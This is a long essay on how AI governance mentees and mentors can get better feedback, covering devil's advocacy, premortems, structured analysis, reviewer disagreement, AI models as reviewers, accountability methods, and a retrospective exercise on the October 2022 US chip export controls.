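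Assigned criticism seems better than none. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, sum up more than 20 years of research on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also offers a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Groups performed better with either method than with expert advice that had no built-in conflict.

Sincere dissent seems to be better still. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared it with devil's advocacy in an experiment described in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each learned that two others agreed with her that it should be low, while a third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. The dissenter either gave a true opinion or played devil's advocate at the experimenter's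 request, but used the same arguments in both cases, which the experimenters had written in advance.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of ways to defend their original view (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*). A follow-up in the same paper measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. A sincere dissenter produced better results than a devil's advocate, whether participants knew that the advocate held the assigned view, knew that the advocate didn't, or weren't told.

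The result for the advocate who believed the assigned view is surprising, because that person differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to dissent. Nemeth offered a partial explanation in Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She said that people cannot argue properly with someone who is pretending, whereas real disagreement stimulates a listener's thinking. She also said that a challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even when the challenger is wrong.

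In the example, the mentor should therefore look for a lawyer who really opposes the reporting law before asking a sympathetic fellow to imitate one. However, a compensation case is much simpler than a policy draft. Participants also heard the arguments in a discussion, and the critic's sincerity might matter less when objections are written. If no opponent is available, an assigned critic is still worth having.

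### What premortems improve

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. A leader briefs the team on a plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until they have covered them all, and the leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

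The article supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened increases the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." Collins points out in *The premortem* that this is a misquotation. The researchers found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the additional ones may have been bad.

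Later studies provide better support, and one measured results much closer to what a mentee needs than a count of reasons. Collins describes this experiment, by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested more effective changes. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying the unexpected problems that had come up in that project.

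A premortem's effect on confidence is harder to interpret. In a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues, which Collins also describes, 178 students assessed a plan for locking down a university during a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did, but confidence also rose most in the premortem group after students thought of solutions. A mentee who has come up with responses to a dozen imagined failures may feel more confident than those responses justify.

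People may also blame imagined failures on causes they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants tended to attribute their imagined failures to things like bad luck rather than their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than other participants to do anything to improve their results. A mentee could write that the bill failed because Congress was gridlocked, and leave the draft unchanged. It might help to ask for at least two causes that the author could have removed by writing a different recommendation.

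Some people with government experience also support premortems. Jim Miller led a team that reviewed military strategies and concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) write that in a couple of dozen reviews, the team always learned something new from a premortem. They favor the method, and learning something new is a weak test of it, but the team did review documents similar to a mentee's.

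### Do structured techniques improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies have done more than most organisations to turn self-criticism into fixed steps. In one well-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether the evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then picks the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in its favour. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

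*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique on 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation. A random half received a half-day of training in it. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from. They knew how large each tribe was and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. The best answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

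| What the analysts did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well each piece told the tribes apart | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the answer | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |

The trained analysts worked more thoroughly but were hardly any more accurate. One reason may be that the technique has no step for base rates (here, the sizes of the tribes), and only three of the 25 trained analysts used them. Only five followed the technique's central rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation. The experiment therefore tested the technique as people use it after half a day of training, which is how a fellow would use it too.

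An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), found that the trained analysts' probabilities were less consistent with one another and marginally less accurate.

The study had only 25 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, and its puzzle was much tidier than real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is plausible, but the table might still help a team see where its members disagree, which this experiment did not test.

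Red-team review is also a set of steps, so a mentor could easily mistake completed forms for evidence of a good draft. The form should at least cover what the analysts' technique left out, and it would take only a minute to add a line for how often similar laws have achieved their aims.

### How far reviewers disagree

In 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested how much its decisions depended on who reviewed a paper. The organisers gave a random tenth of the submissions to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 882 papers that remained when authors received their first reviews.

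The committees made opposite decisions on 23% of the papers. They would have disagreed on about 35% if they had accepted the same share of papers at random. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 gave nearly the same results.

Many of the disputed papers were borderline. When the organisers later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, the leaders said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way, and in only 7% that the other committee had been right. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

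A mentee with one reviewer is worse off than these authors, because a committee averages several opinions. The two committees' average scores for a paper, before discussion, had a correlation of 0.575. If each committee had three reviewers, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between two single reviewers:

0.575 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.575) ≈ 0.31

One reviewer's overall verdict is therefore a weak guide to the next reviewer's. *The Review Lottery* (2026) supports the assumption of three reviewers, because its simulation of three-person committees produced about the same rate of disagreement as the 2021 experiment.

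In red-team review, specific objections matter more than verdicts, and reviewers also differ in the objections they raise. In Kim and colleagues' study, a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first one's criticisms. If that figure applied to policy drafts and reviewers missed objections independently of one another, one reviewer would miss 74% of the objections another expert would raise. Two reviewers would both miss 55%, and all three of a group of three would miss 41%. Serious flaws may be easier to spot than these figures suggest, since the average includes minor points. But reviewers with similar backgrounds miss the same things, so adding more of them helps less than the calculation implies.

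A mentee should therefore not take one reviewer's silence about a paragraph as approval, nor rewrite a whole draft because one reviewer disliked it. An objection deserves an answer on its merits even if only one reviewer raised it. If only one human reviewer is available, the mentor can ask them to check the two or three assumptions they know most about, and find another way to check the rest.

### AI models as reviewers

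AI models can provide extra reviews, and by some measures they already review well. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same 82 papers, with access to any accompanying data and code. The scientists then judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
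|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best humans, but a larger share of their points were useful. The comparison may slightly favor the AI reviewers, because each could raise at most five points while human reviewers had no limit. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human had raised, and 82% of those were correct. Common faults included not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of long documents and exaggerating minor problems. Much stronger models had come out by December 2026, so a mentee can probably now get better reviews than these scores suggest.

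Several AI reviewers are less useful than their number suggests, because they repeat each other more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms, one from each of two reviewers of the same paper. The criticisms matched 21% of the time when both reviewers were AI models and 3% when both were human. Together, the three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

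In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found similar repetition across different papers. They had AI agents review 60 submissions to ICLR, another machine learning conference. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The researchers also had an AI model rewrite papers without improving the science, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. A mentee who asks a chatbot to grade successive drafts may therefore see the grade rise because the prose now suits the chatbot.

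In red-team review, a mentee wants reviewers to notice different things, and their agreement is valuable only if they are right. *APRES* (2026) counts consistency in favour of AI reviewers, reporting that AI models can agree on accepting or rejecting papers much more often than the NeurIPS committees did. Giving the models different roles can vary their reviews. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), AI reviewers with "permissive" and "critical" personas diverged strongly from the others.

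Personas may make a reviewer harsher or milder without giving it the knowledge a real opponent would have. *DOCKET* (2026) is the closest test to a mentee's situation, because it compares AI feedback on draft US federal regulations with comments from the public. Only 18–30% of the AI feedback matched human comments. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific papers, 74% of AI criticisms matched a point from at least one human reviewer. AI models may be worse at anticipating objections to policy than to science, but the two studies used different methods, so the gap is only suggestive.

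The AI feedback in *DOCKET* was general and lacked the citations and personal experience that human commenters provided. Most of the models also favoured the government, agreeing with up to 68% of its claims but as few as 26% of labour unions'. Giving the models personas did not fix this. If a draft recommends a new federal power, an AI reviewer may therefore say too little about why people would resist it.

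An AI model can also play devil's advocate in a meeting. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests this as an alternative to human advocates, who often argue superficially for views they don't hold. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which tested an AI advocate in group decisions, a junior member said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. The effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted it was worth the effort. A mentee who is reluctant to contradict a mentor might still welcome the help.

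It probably makes the most sense to use AI before the human review. The mentee lists the draft's assumptions unaided, asks a model for objections that quote the draft, and checks each objection. The reviewers then receive a draft with fewer routine errors and can spend their time on what they know from experience.

### When criticism teaches the wrong lesson

Reviewers who share the author's assumptions can find many small faults in a draft and still miss the largest one. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Convertino and others in which nine groups of three students analysed evidence together. Confirmation bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. The experiment was too small to be conclusive, but the risk is obvious in a fellowship whose members have read the same reports and expect AI to advance at the same speed. If all the reviewers think the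 government should regulate AI, they may not ask whether the agency in the draft could do the job. The mentor can ask each reviewer beforehand whether they agree with the recommendation and, if they all do, find another reviewer who doesn't.

People can also list objections without acting on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams at the start of year-long projects to make a computer game. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons why its project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet few teams made their games simpler. The mentor can check for this problem in their record of changes to the drafts. If three reviews in a row have changed only the wording, either the drafts are unusually good or the author is answering objections without considering them.

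The mentee may instead learn to be too cautious. Reviewers object to bold claims within days, while any benefit from a bold recommendation takes years to appear. A mentee who learns from the faster feedback will write sentences that nobody can attack, such as "policymakers should consider options for improving incident reporting." Miller and Rosenblum warn that participants in a premortem may water down a plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk, and that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside.

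A mentor can guard against this by comparing the first draft with the last and asking who would have to act differently under each. In the example, the revised recommendation still requires companies to report incidents and exposes them to fines, so the objections have made it more precise without weakening it. If the author had dropped the fines to satisfy the company lawyer, the draft would have attracted fewer objections but given companies less reason to comply. The mentor can also ask each reviewer to name one thing the author should keep even if others attack it.

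## Using the reactions of mentors, readers and officials

A mentee can check a red-team reviewer's objections one at a time, but most reactions are vaguer. A mentor likes a draft, a senior researcher asks to hear more, a Senate aide requests a call, or an employer offers a job. These reactions depend partly on things that have little to do with whether the work is right, even though each feels like a verdict on it. The timings in this table are rough estimates.

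| Signal | When it arrives | What it mostly measures | How poor work can win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's opinion | Days | Fit with what the mentor knows and believes | Repeating the mentor's views in good prose |
| Interest from senior researchers | Minutes to weeks | Whether a question strikes people in the field as new and important | Posing a clever puzzle that no decision depends on |
| Requests from officials | Days to months | Timing, clarity and being known | Telling an office what it hoped to hear |
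| Job offers | Weeks to months after applying | Writing, teamwork and the employer's needs | Polished samples on a subject the interviewers can't check |
| Adoption of a proposal | Months to years | Fit with what an institution can and wants to do | Being cheap, familiar or convenient |
| Citations | One to several years | How visible and usable a text is to other writers | A famous co-author or heavy promotion |

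### Following the interest of senior people

In 2021 Toby Shevlane, who was finishing a doctorate on AI governance, advised newcomers to think like entrepreneurs whose customers are the research community. He estimated that 80–100% of a beginner's project ideas are bad, so he recommended writing out at least ten and asking someone more senior to rank the best few. A beginner who pushes a single idea may get polite interest, which is much less informative than a ranking. He also told beginners to notice when a listener becomes absorbed in a question, and to rebuild the project around that exact question.

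Shevlane gave two examples from his own work. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, many AI researchers reacted angrily on Twitter, and he dropped his plans for the day to collect their tweets. Colleagues were more excited by the collection than he had expected, so he extended it and made GPT-2 a case study in his doctorate. Later, he noticed that AI researchers were defending the release of risky models with an argument borrowed from computer security, where publishing a flaw helps people fix it. He doubted that society could "patch" itself against AI misuse so easily. A colleague at a GovAI meeting called the point interesting and original, and a senior researcher offered to write it up with him. The resulting paper became his most successful.

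In his third example, by contrast, colleagues were lukewarm about his early idea for a paper on "structured access", which means letting people use an AI model through a controlled channel without handing over the model itself. He wrote it anyway, and people became enthusiastic when they saw a draft and heard a talk. Shevlane explained that by then he had enough experience to trust his own ideas a little more. A beginner who followed his advice might have dropped the project.

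He picked these three projects as examples because they went well, and he judged them largely by how people received them. They show that early interest can predict later interest. To find out whether early interest predicts useful research, someone would also have to count the projects that excited senior people but produced nothing useful.

Several readers argued with him in the comments. One critic thought the advice optimised for pleasing senior researchers, and that some of the best early work in AI safety had come from people who followed their curiosity and ignored authority. This critic estimated that about 20% of the students at a selective summer programme already had generally good ideas. He worried more that most people can retrain their intuitions within about three years, so a student who arrives with a good question may swap it for a related one that has supervisors and journals,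 and come to sincerely prefer it. He suspected that this had happened in physics, where senior people told generations of students to leave the foundations of quantum mechanics alone.

A researcher from Berkeley defended the advice. He thought more than 95% of incoming AI doctoral students there had bad ideas, mostly because they didn't know the existing work, had misread the field's goals or lacked hands-on experience. He predicted that over 80% of graduates would call their first ideas significantly worse than their later ones. He called the physics example a just-so story, and pointed out that one paper the critic admired came from young researchers who had talked a lot with established ones. His rule was to defer to experts for about three years and then trust one's intuitions.

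As the critic noted, the predicted survey wouldn't settle much, because people whose taste had got worse would also prefer their later ideas. But the Berkeley researcher's reasons suggest treating two kinds of rejection differently. If the senior person rejects an idea because somebody published it in 2019, they can name the paper, and the mentee should defer to them. If the senior person just isn't excited, the mentee has learned more about the audience than about the idea. Ranking their own ten ideas before showing them to anyone would help mentees, as would asking two senior people who disagree about AI policy to rank them too. If the mentee ranks an idea first and both senior people rank it last, it is worth discussing before the mentee drops it.

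### What experience adds to a mentor's judgement

Deferring to senior people makes sense if they can tell good ideas from bad ones, but they learned AI governance from the same late and ambiguous results as everyone else. The best evidence on how much experience helps in such conditions is Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which Kahneman and Klein relied on. Over almost 20 years, he collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, according to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), which he co-wrote.

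The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They barely beat a forecaster who gives every outcome an equal chance. They did worse than a simple rule that recent trends will continue, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. Experts with more experience did no better than those with less, and experts did no better on their own specialism than on other subjects.

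However, the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so knowledge did help up to a point, which Cato Unbound puts near the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. A mentor with 15 years in Washington may therefore have little advantage over a well-read mentee on a question such as who will control the Senate in 2031.

Thinking style made more difference. Tetlock found that "foxes", experts who combined many ideas and doubted them all, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. A mentee choosing between mentors could ask each what they have changed their mind about recently.

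The experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, so a mentor may honestly remember a better forecasting record than they have.

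The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy. The study therefore shows that experts are overconfident about disputed matters, but provides little evidence about matters on which they agree. This is a fair point, and experts agree on much of what a mentor tells a beginner, such as which committee handles export controls. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock calls the idea that his book justifies ignoring experts "a somewhat dangerous misreading". He also did not test whether experts can spot a gap in an argument or choose a good research question, which is what mentees most often ask of them.

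Mentors also learn some things from quick, frequent feedback, which is one of the conditions for trusting an intuition. Someone who has sent a hundred memos to congressional offices knows which ones got a reply. One advocate who briefed Congress on AI learned in one month that at least five offices were unaware that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In defence research, a Pentagon official told a researcher that a report was useful but hard to read. The researcher hired a graphic designer, and officials and congressional staff soon began sharing the new version widely. Experience like this can make a mentor reliable on how an office will read a memo, but it gives them no special insight into what the policy in the memo would do.

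### Judging the method or the result

Even if mentors can't foresee which advice will work, they have to decide what to judge a mentee on. They can judge how the mentee reached a decision (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Judging the process seems fairer when luck plays a large part, and many psychologists have preferred it because fear of bad results can make people defensive and less thoughtful.

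Experimental results are more mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reported three studies in which people made judgements from several cues, and found that process accountability improved judgement in simple tasks but not in complex ones. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments and found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. People judged on outcomes did better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, while people judged on process did better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks.

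Those averages are unreliable. Results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity, and the review classed thinking up new products as a simple task. It also lists the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for a forecasting tournament and for the second round of a simulation that began with 90 people. This looks like a copying error and may have distorted the totals.

The tournament, which was the last year of the Good Judgment Project, is the closest of these experiments to a mentee's work. Researchers gave forecasters the same training and then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on method or on both equally. Half of the method score came from signs of effort, such as how often people updated their forecasts and linked to sources, and half from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. The table shows the Brier score (from 0 to 2) of each group's average forecast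 and how often readers changed their own forecasts after seeing the group's reasons.

| Judged on | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The people judged on method persuaded readers most often, but their own forecasts were the least accurate. When readers changed their forecasts, they gained about the same accuracy whichever group had persuaded them. So a mentor who finds a memo convincing has learned that the mentee explains things well, which is valuable, but should be careful about inferring that the mentee is right.

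For individual forecasters, the gap between the accuracy and method groups was only about 0.02, and those judged on both did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone. The tournament also had 137 questions with definite answers, far more than a policy mentee gets. The mixed system seems the easiest to copy. The mentor judges short-term forecasts by their scores, and judges recommendations that nobody can score yet by the reasoning behind them.

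Neither kind of judging should start too early. Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on idea generation*, asked 147 people to think of ideas for a product and found that holding people accountable for outcomes reduced the number of ideas. A mentor who wants ten project ideas should make it clear that nobody will judge the mentee for the bad ones.

### Being heard and being right

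Requests from officials and the adoption of a proposal are worth having, because advice can't help if nobody hears it, but they are poor evidence that the advice was good. A request often depends on timing. Brundage (2024), who then managed a policy team at OpenAI, warns that a paper published in February may be less helpful than the same paper in January. An official who needs an answer by Friday will call someone they know who writes clearly, and may never find out whether the answer was correct.

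Adoption can be almost unrelated to quality even when everyone has good evidence. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of "nudges", small changes to things like official letters. The cities adopted 27% of the nudges, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which ones. The best predictor was whether the city had tested the nudge in a letter or message it already sent, probably because staff can revise an existing letter more easily than start a new one. In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins (2024) points out that the cities adopted 25% of the nudges whose measured effect was negative.

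If agencies adopted 30% of sound proposals and 25% of unsound ones (invented figures), learning that an agency had adopted a proposal would raise an undecided reader's confidence that it is sound from 50% to only about 55%. City letters are minor, and a national AI law would get far more scrutiny. But it would also face lobbying, party politics and the news cycle, so it isn't obvious that quality would count for more.

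One practical lesson from the study is that a mentee's proposal to add two questions to a form companies already fill in will probably have more influence than a proposal for a new form. But its success would not prove that the questions were the right ones.

Organisations have the same difficulty judging their own results. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) cites a growing number of requests for expert input from governments and AI companies, events with ministers and company staff, and a researcher's role as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models. It also reports that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. These are reasonable things to count, and they show reach and demand, but not whether the advice improved any policy.

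Even the 60% is hard to interpret. GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows, and people who get through such a competition might have found jobs in the field anyway. Comparing the fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place would better show what the fellowship added.

Some critics think that most AI governance research has little connection to policy. The head of a small advocacy group in Washington estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 200 full-time researchers on the subject but only 56 advocates. He ranked work by its distance from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law changes them directly, lobbying for the law is one step away, drafting it is two, commenting on proposals is three, and general theory is four. Because the work can fail to have an effect at any step, he wanted many researchers to become advocates. He suggested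 that researchers who believe they have influence ask themselves which officials they spoke to that month and what those officials promised to do differently.

He counted people by making quick judgements from websites and LinkedIn pages, and his own group had been struggling to get funding for advocacy. Still, his questions are a good way for a mentee to test whether anyone is listening, though not whether the advice is sound. He himself argued that a mediocre policy with strong backing in the right month will often beat an excellent one without that backing. Research is still needed to find out which policies are mediocre.

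### Citations and job offers

Citations arrive too late to help during a fellowship, and they depend heavily on visibility. Shevlane recommended presenting the same work as an article, a blog post, a Twitter thread, a talk and a podcast interview, and noted that a well-known co-author attracts readers. These tactics would help bad work find an audience as much as good work. Citations also miss policy readers, such as an aide who copies a paragraph into a briefing. Brundage writes that fair credit is uncommon in policy, where a contribution may be one unnamed part of a much larger document, and he advises people to keep a record of what they helped with. For a mentee, a private list of who used which paragraph, and for what, will be more informative than a citation count.

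A job offer is more informative, because the employer has read the work closely and will bear the consequences of a bad hire. Brundage calls written output the currency of AI policy careers, and says that interviewers also assess things a CV doesn't capture, such as how someone works with others. An offer is therefore decent evidence that a mentee writes well and would be a useful colleague. It is weaker evidence that their conclusions are right, especially if the employer already agreed with them. A rejection is not very informative, because Brundage's impression in 2024 was that junior applicants far outnumbered jobs, so most would be rejected however good they were.

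### Taking a mentor's comment apart

A mentor who says "I don't think this works" could mean that a fact is wrong, that the argument is missing a step, that they dislike the style, or that Congress won't go for it. Each problem needs a different response, and a mentee who can't tell which one the mentor means will probably accept every comment or dispute every comment. The mentor can help by labelling each important comment with the kind of problem it raises and a confidence level, meaning the chance that a particular check would confirm the comment. Here are four invented comments on a memo about testing AI models before release.

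| Kind of comment | What the mentor writes | Confidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | "The June 2026 order doesn't oblige developers to share models. It invites them to." | 98% | Read the order |
| Weak reasoning | "You say 30 days is enough because one test took ten. One quick test doesn't show that slow ones are rare." | 85% | Ask a second reader whether the conclusion follows |
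| Taste | "Open with the recommendation and cut the history." | 60% | Show both versions to a former congressional aide |
| Political judgement | "No committee will approve anything that looks like licensing before July." | 70% | Score it on 1 July 2027 |

When a mentor comments on a memo, the mentee corrects any factual error the mentor points out, or produces a source showing that the mentor is mistaken. The mentee should answer comments about reasoning in writing, even if only to reject them, but may decline comments about taste. If the mentor makes a political judgement, the mentee writes down their own probability next to the mentor's before deciding whether to change the memo.

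Over time, mentees can use the record of those political judgements to decide how far to trust the mentor. If a mentor makes 40 judgements about separate events, each at 80% confidence, about 32 should turn out right. If only 24 do, the mentor is about as overconfident as Tetlock's experts, and later mentees can adjust the mentor's stated confidence downwards. Few mentors have seen such a record of their own judgement, so they may learn as much from it as the mentee does.

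Nobody appears to have tested this format on AI governance trainees, and it has drawbacks. A mentor with an hour a week can't label fifty comments, so they might label only the five or so that would change the draft most. Mentees may also dismiss anything marked as taste, although experienced people sometimes sense a real problem before they can explain it. Brundage has found that feedback that seems wrong often contains more truth than he first thought. He also cites a saying among writers that negative comments usually have a point but the suggested fixes are rarely right. A mentee can ask what bothered the mentor about the opening and then fix it another way.

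The same labels work for feedback on project ideas. Suppose a mentor says nobody will care about one of a mentee's ten ideas. The mentee can ask whether someone has already done it, whether the answer would change any decision, whether the mentor finds it dull, or whether no office will take it up this year. If the only objection is that the mentor finds it dull, the mentee has a good case for spending a week on a rough draft and showing it to someone else.

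## Practising on past cases and simulated crises

A mentee who forecasts the effects of a policy decision made in 2022 can check those forecasts the same afternoon. The mentor supplies documents from before a cut-off date, and the mentee writes down probabilities for what will happen next and recommends what to do. The mentor then reveals what happened, perhaps six months at a time so that the mentee can revise the forecasts. The feedback is fast but still ambiguous, because a policy's results have several causes and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

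### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. In the exercise, it is 6 October and the mentee has the text of the rule as a draft. The department wants to know whether to publish it now or wait until allies agree to similar controls. The mentor could supply these documents:

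- The rule itself, which covers chips that reach one threshold for computing power and another for how fast they exchange data with other chips.
- Nvidia's filing of 31 August, which told investors that a new licence requirement could affect about $400 million of sales to China in one quarter.
- A September speech by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, about keeping as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.
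- The latest annual reports of ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, whose machines Chinese chip factories need.
- News reports from July that Washington was pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML selling some older machines to China.
- A short history of the American restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and 2020, for base rates.

A mentor who knows that the Dutch eventually agreed may include the July reports for that reason, and so give away the answer. A fixed rule for choosing the material is safer, such as including every article on chip exports that one newspaper published in the previous three months.

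These questions have documented answers:

| Question | What happened |
|---|---|
| Will Nvidia offer China a modified chip that escapes the rule by the end of 2022? | Yes, in November |
| Will China file a complaint at the World Trade Organization by the end of 2022? | Yes, on 12 December |
| Will the Netherlands and Japan both have new controls on chipmaking machines in force by the end of 2023? | Yes, Japan from July and the Netherlands from September |
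| Will South Korea adopt similar controls by the end of 2023? | No |
| Will China restrict exports of a material used in chips by the end of 2023? | Yes, gallium and germanium from August |
| Will China halt exports of rare earths to the United States by the end of 2023? | No |
| Will the United States tighten its limits on chips by the end of 2023? | Yes, in October |

The mentor can score these like any other forecasts, but the reasons are more instructive. For example, the rule applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia only needed to slow the connections. Its A100 chip exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, and the A800, the version for China, at 400. A mentee who read the draft closely could have predicted this, and the habit of looking for the cheapest way to comply is useful for other rules too.

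The questions also need careful wording. China said its controls on gallium and germanium protected national security and were not aimed at any country, while many observers saw them as retaliation. The question therefore covers whether China restricted a material, which anyone can check, but not China's motive.

The mentee's advice is harder to mark. The United States acted first and two important allies followed within a year, which may count in favour of publishing immediately, but nobody knows whether waiting would have brought them in sooner or delayed them. Chinese factories also kept buying in the meantime, and China accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023, although ASML said that it was mostly filling older orders.

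The effect on Chinese AI progress is still disputed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which was close to the best American models, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 was another chip Nvidia had designed to escape the 2022 rule, so V3 is evidence that the original thresholds were too loose, and weaker evidence about what a stricter rule would have done. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

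In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US controls on chip exports to China a failure that had spurred on Chinese competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that same year that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important, because China would still need huge numbers of chips to keep up. Each had a commercial reason for his view, since Huang wanted to sell chips to China and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers. The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and loosened some of them in 2025, which makes the effect of the 2022 rules even harder to isolate.

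The mentee can still estimate how much closer Chinese models would have come to American ones by the end of 2024 without the controls. The mentor can't reveal an answer, but can show the mentee the DeepSeek report and Liang's remark one at a time and see whether the estimate moves in a sensible direction.

### When the mentee already knows what happened

Most people who apply for an AI governance fellowship have heard of the A800 and DeepSeek, so even an honest mentee will find the true outcome more obvious than it was in 2022. The chip case is therefore better for demonstrating the method than for measuring anyone's judgement.

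The simplest remedy is to use an obscure case, such as a state's rule on automated hiring tools or a safety standard for some industrial machine. The mentor can also disguise a case by changing the names of the countries and products, but the disguise has to be thorough. Anyone would recognise a case in which Country A stops selling Country B a tiny component used in AI. However, removing too much detail deprives the mentee of clues like the two thresholds. With either method, the mentee should say at the start whether they recognise the case, and should not ask an AI model for help, since its training data may include the outcome.

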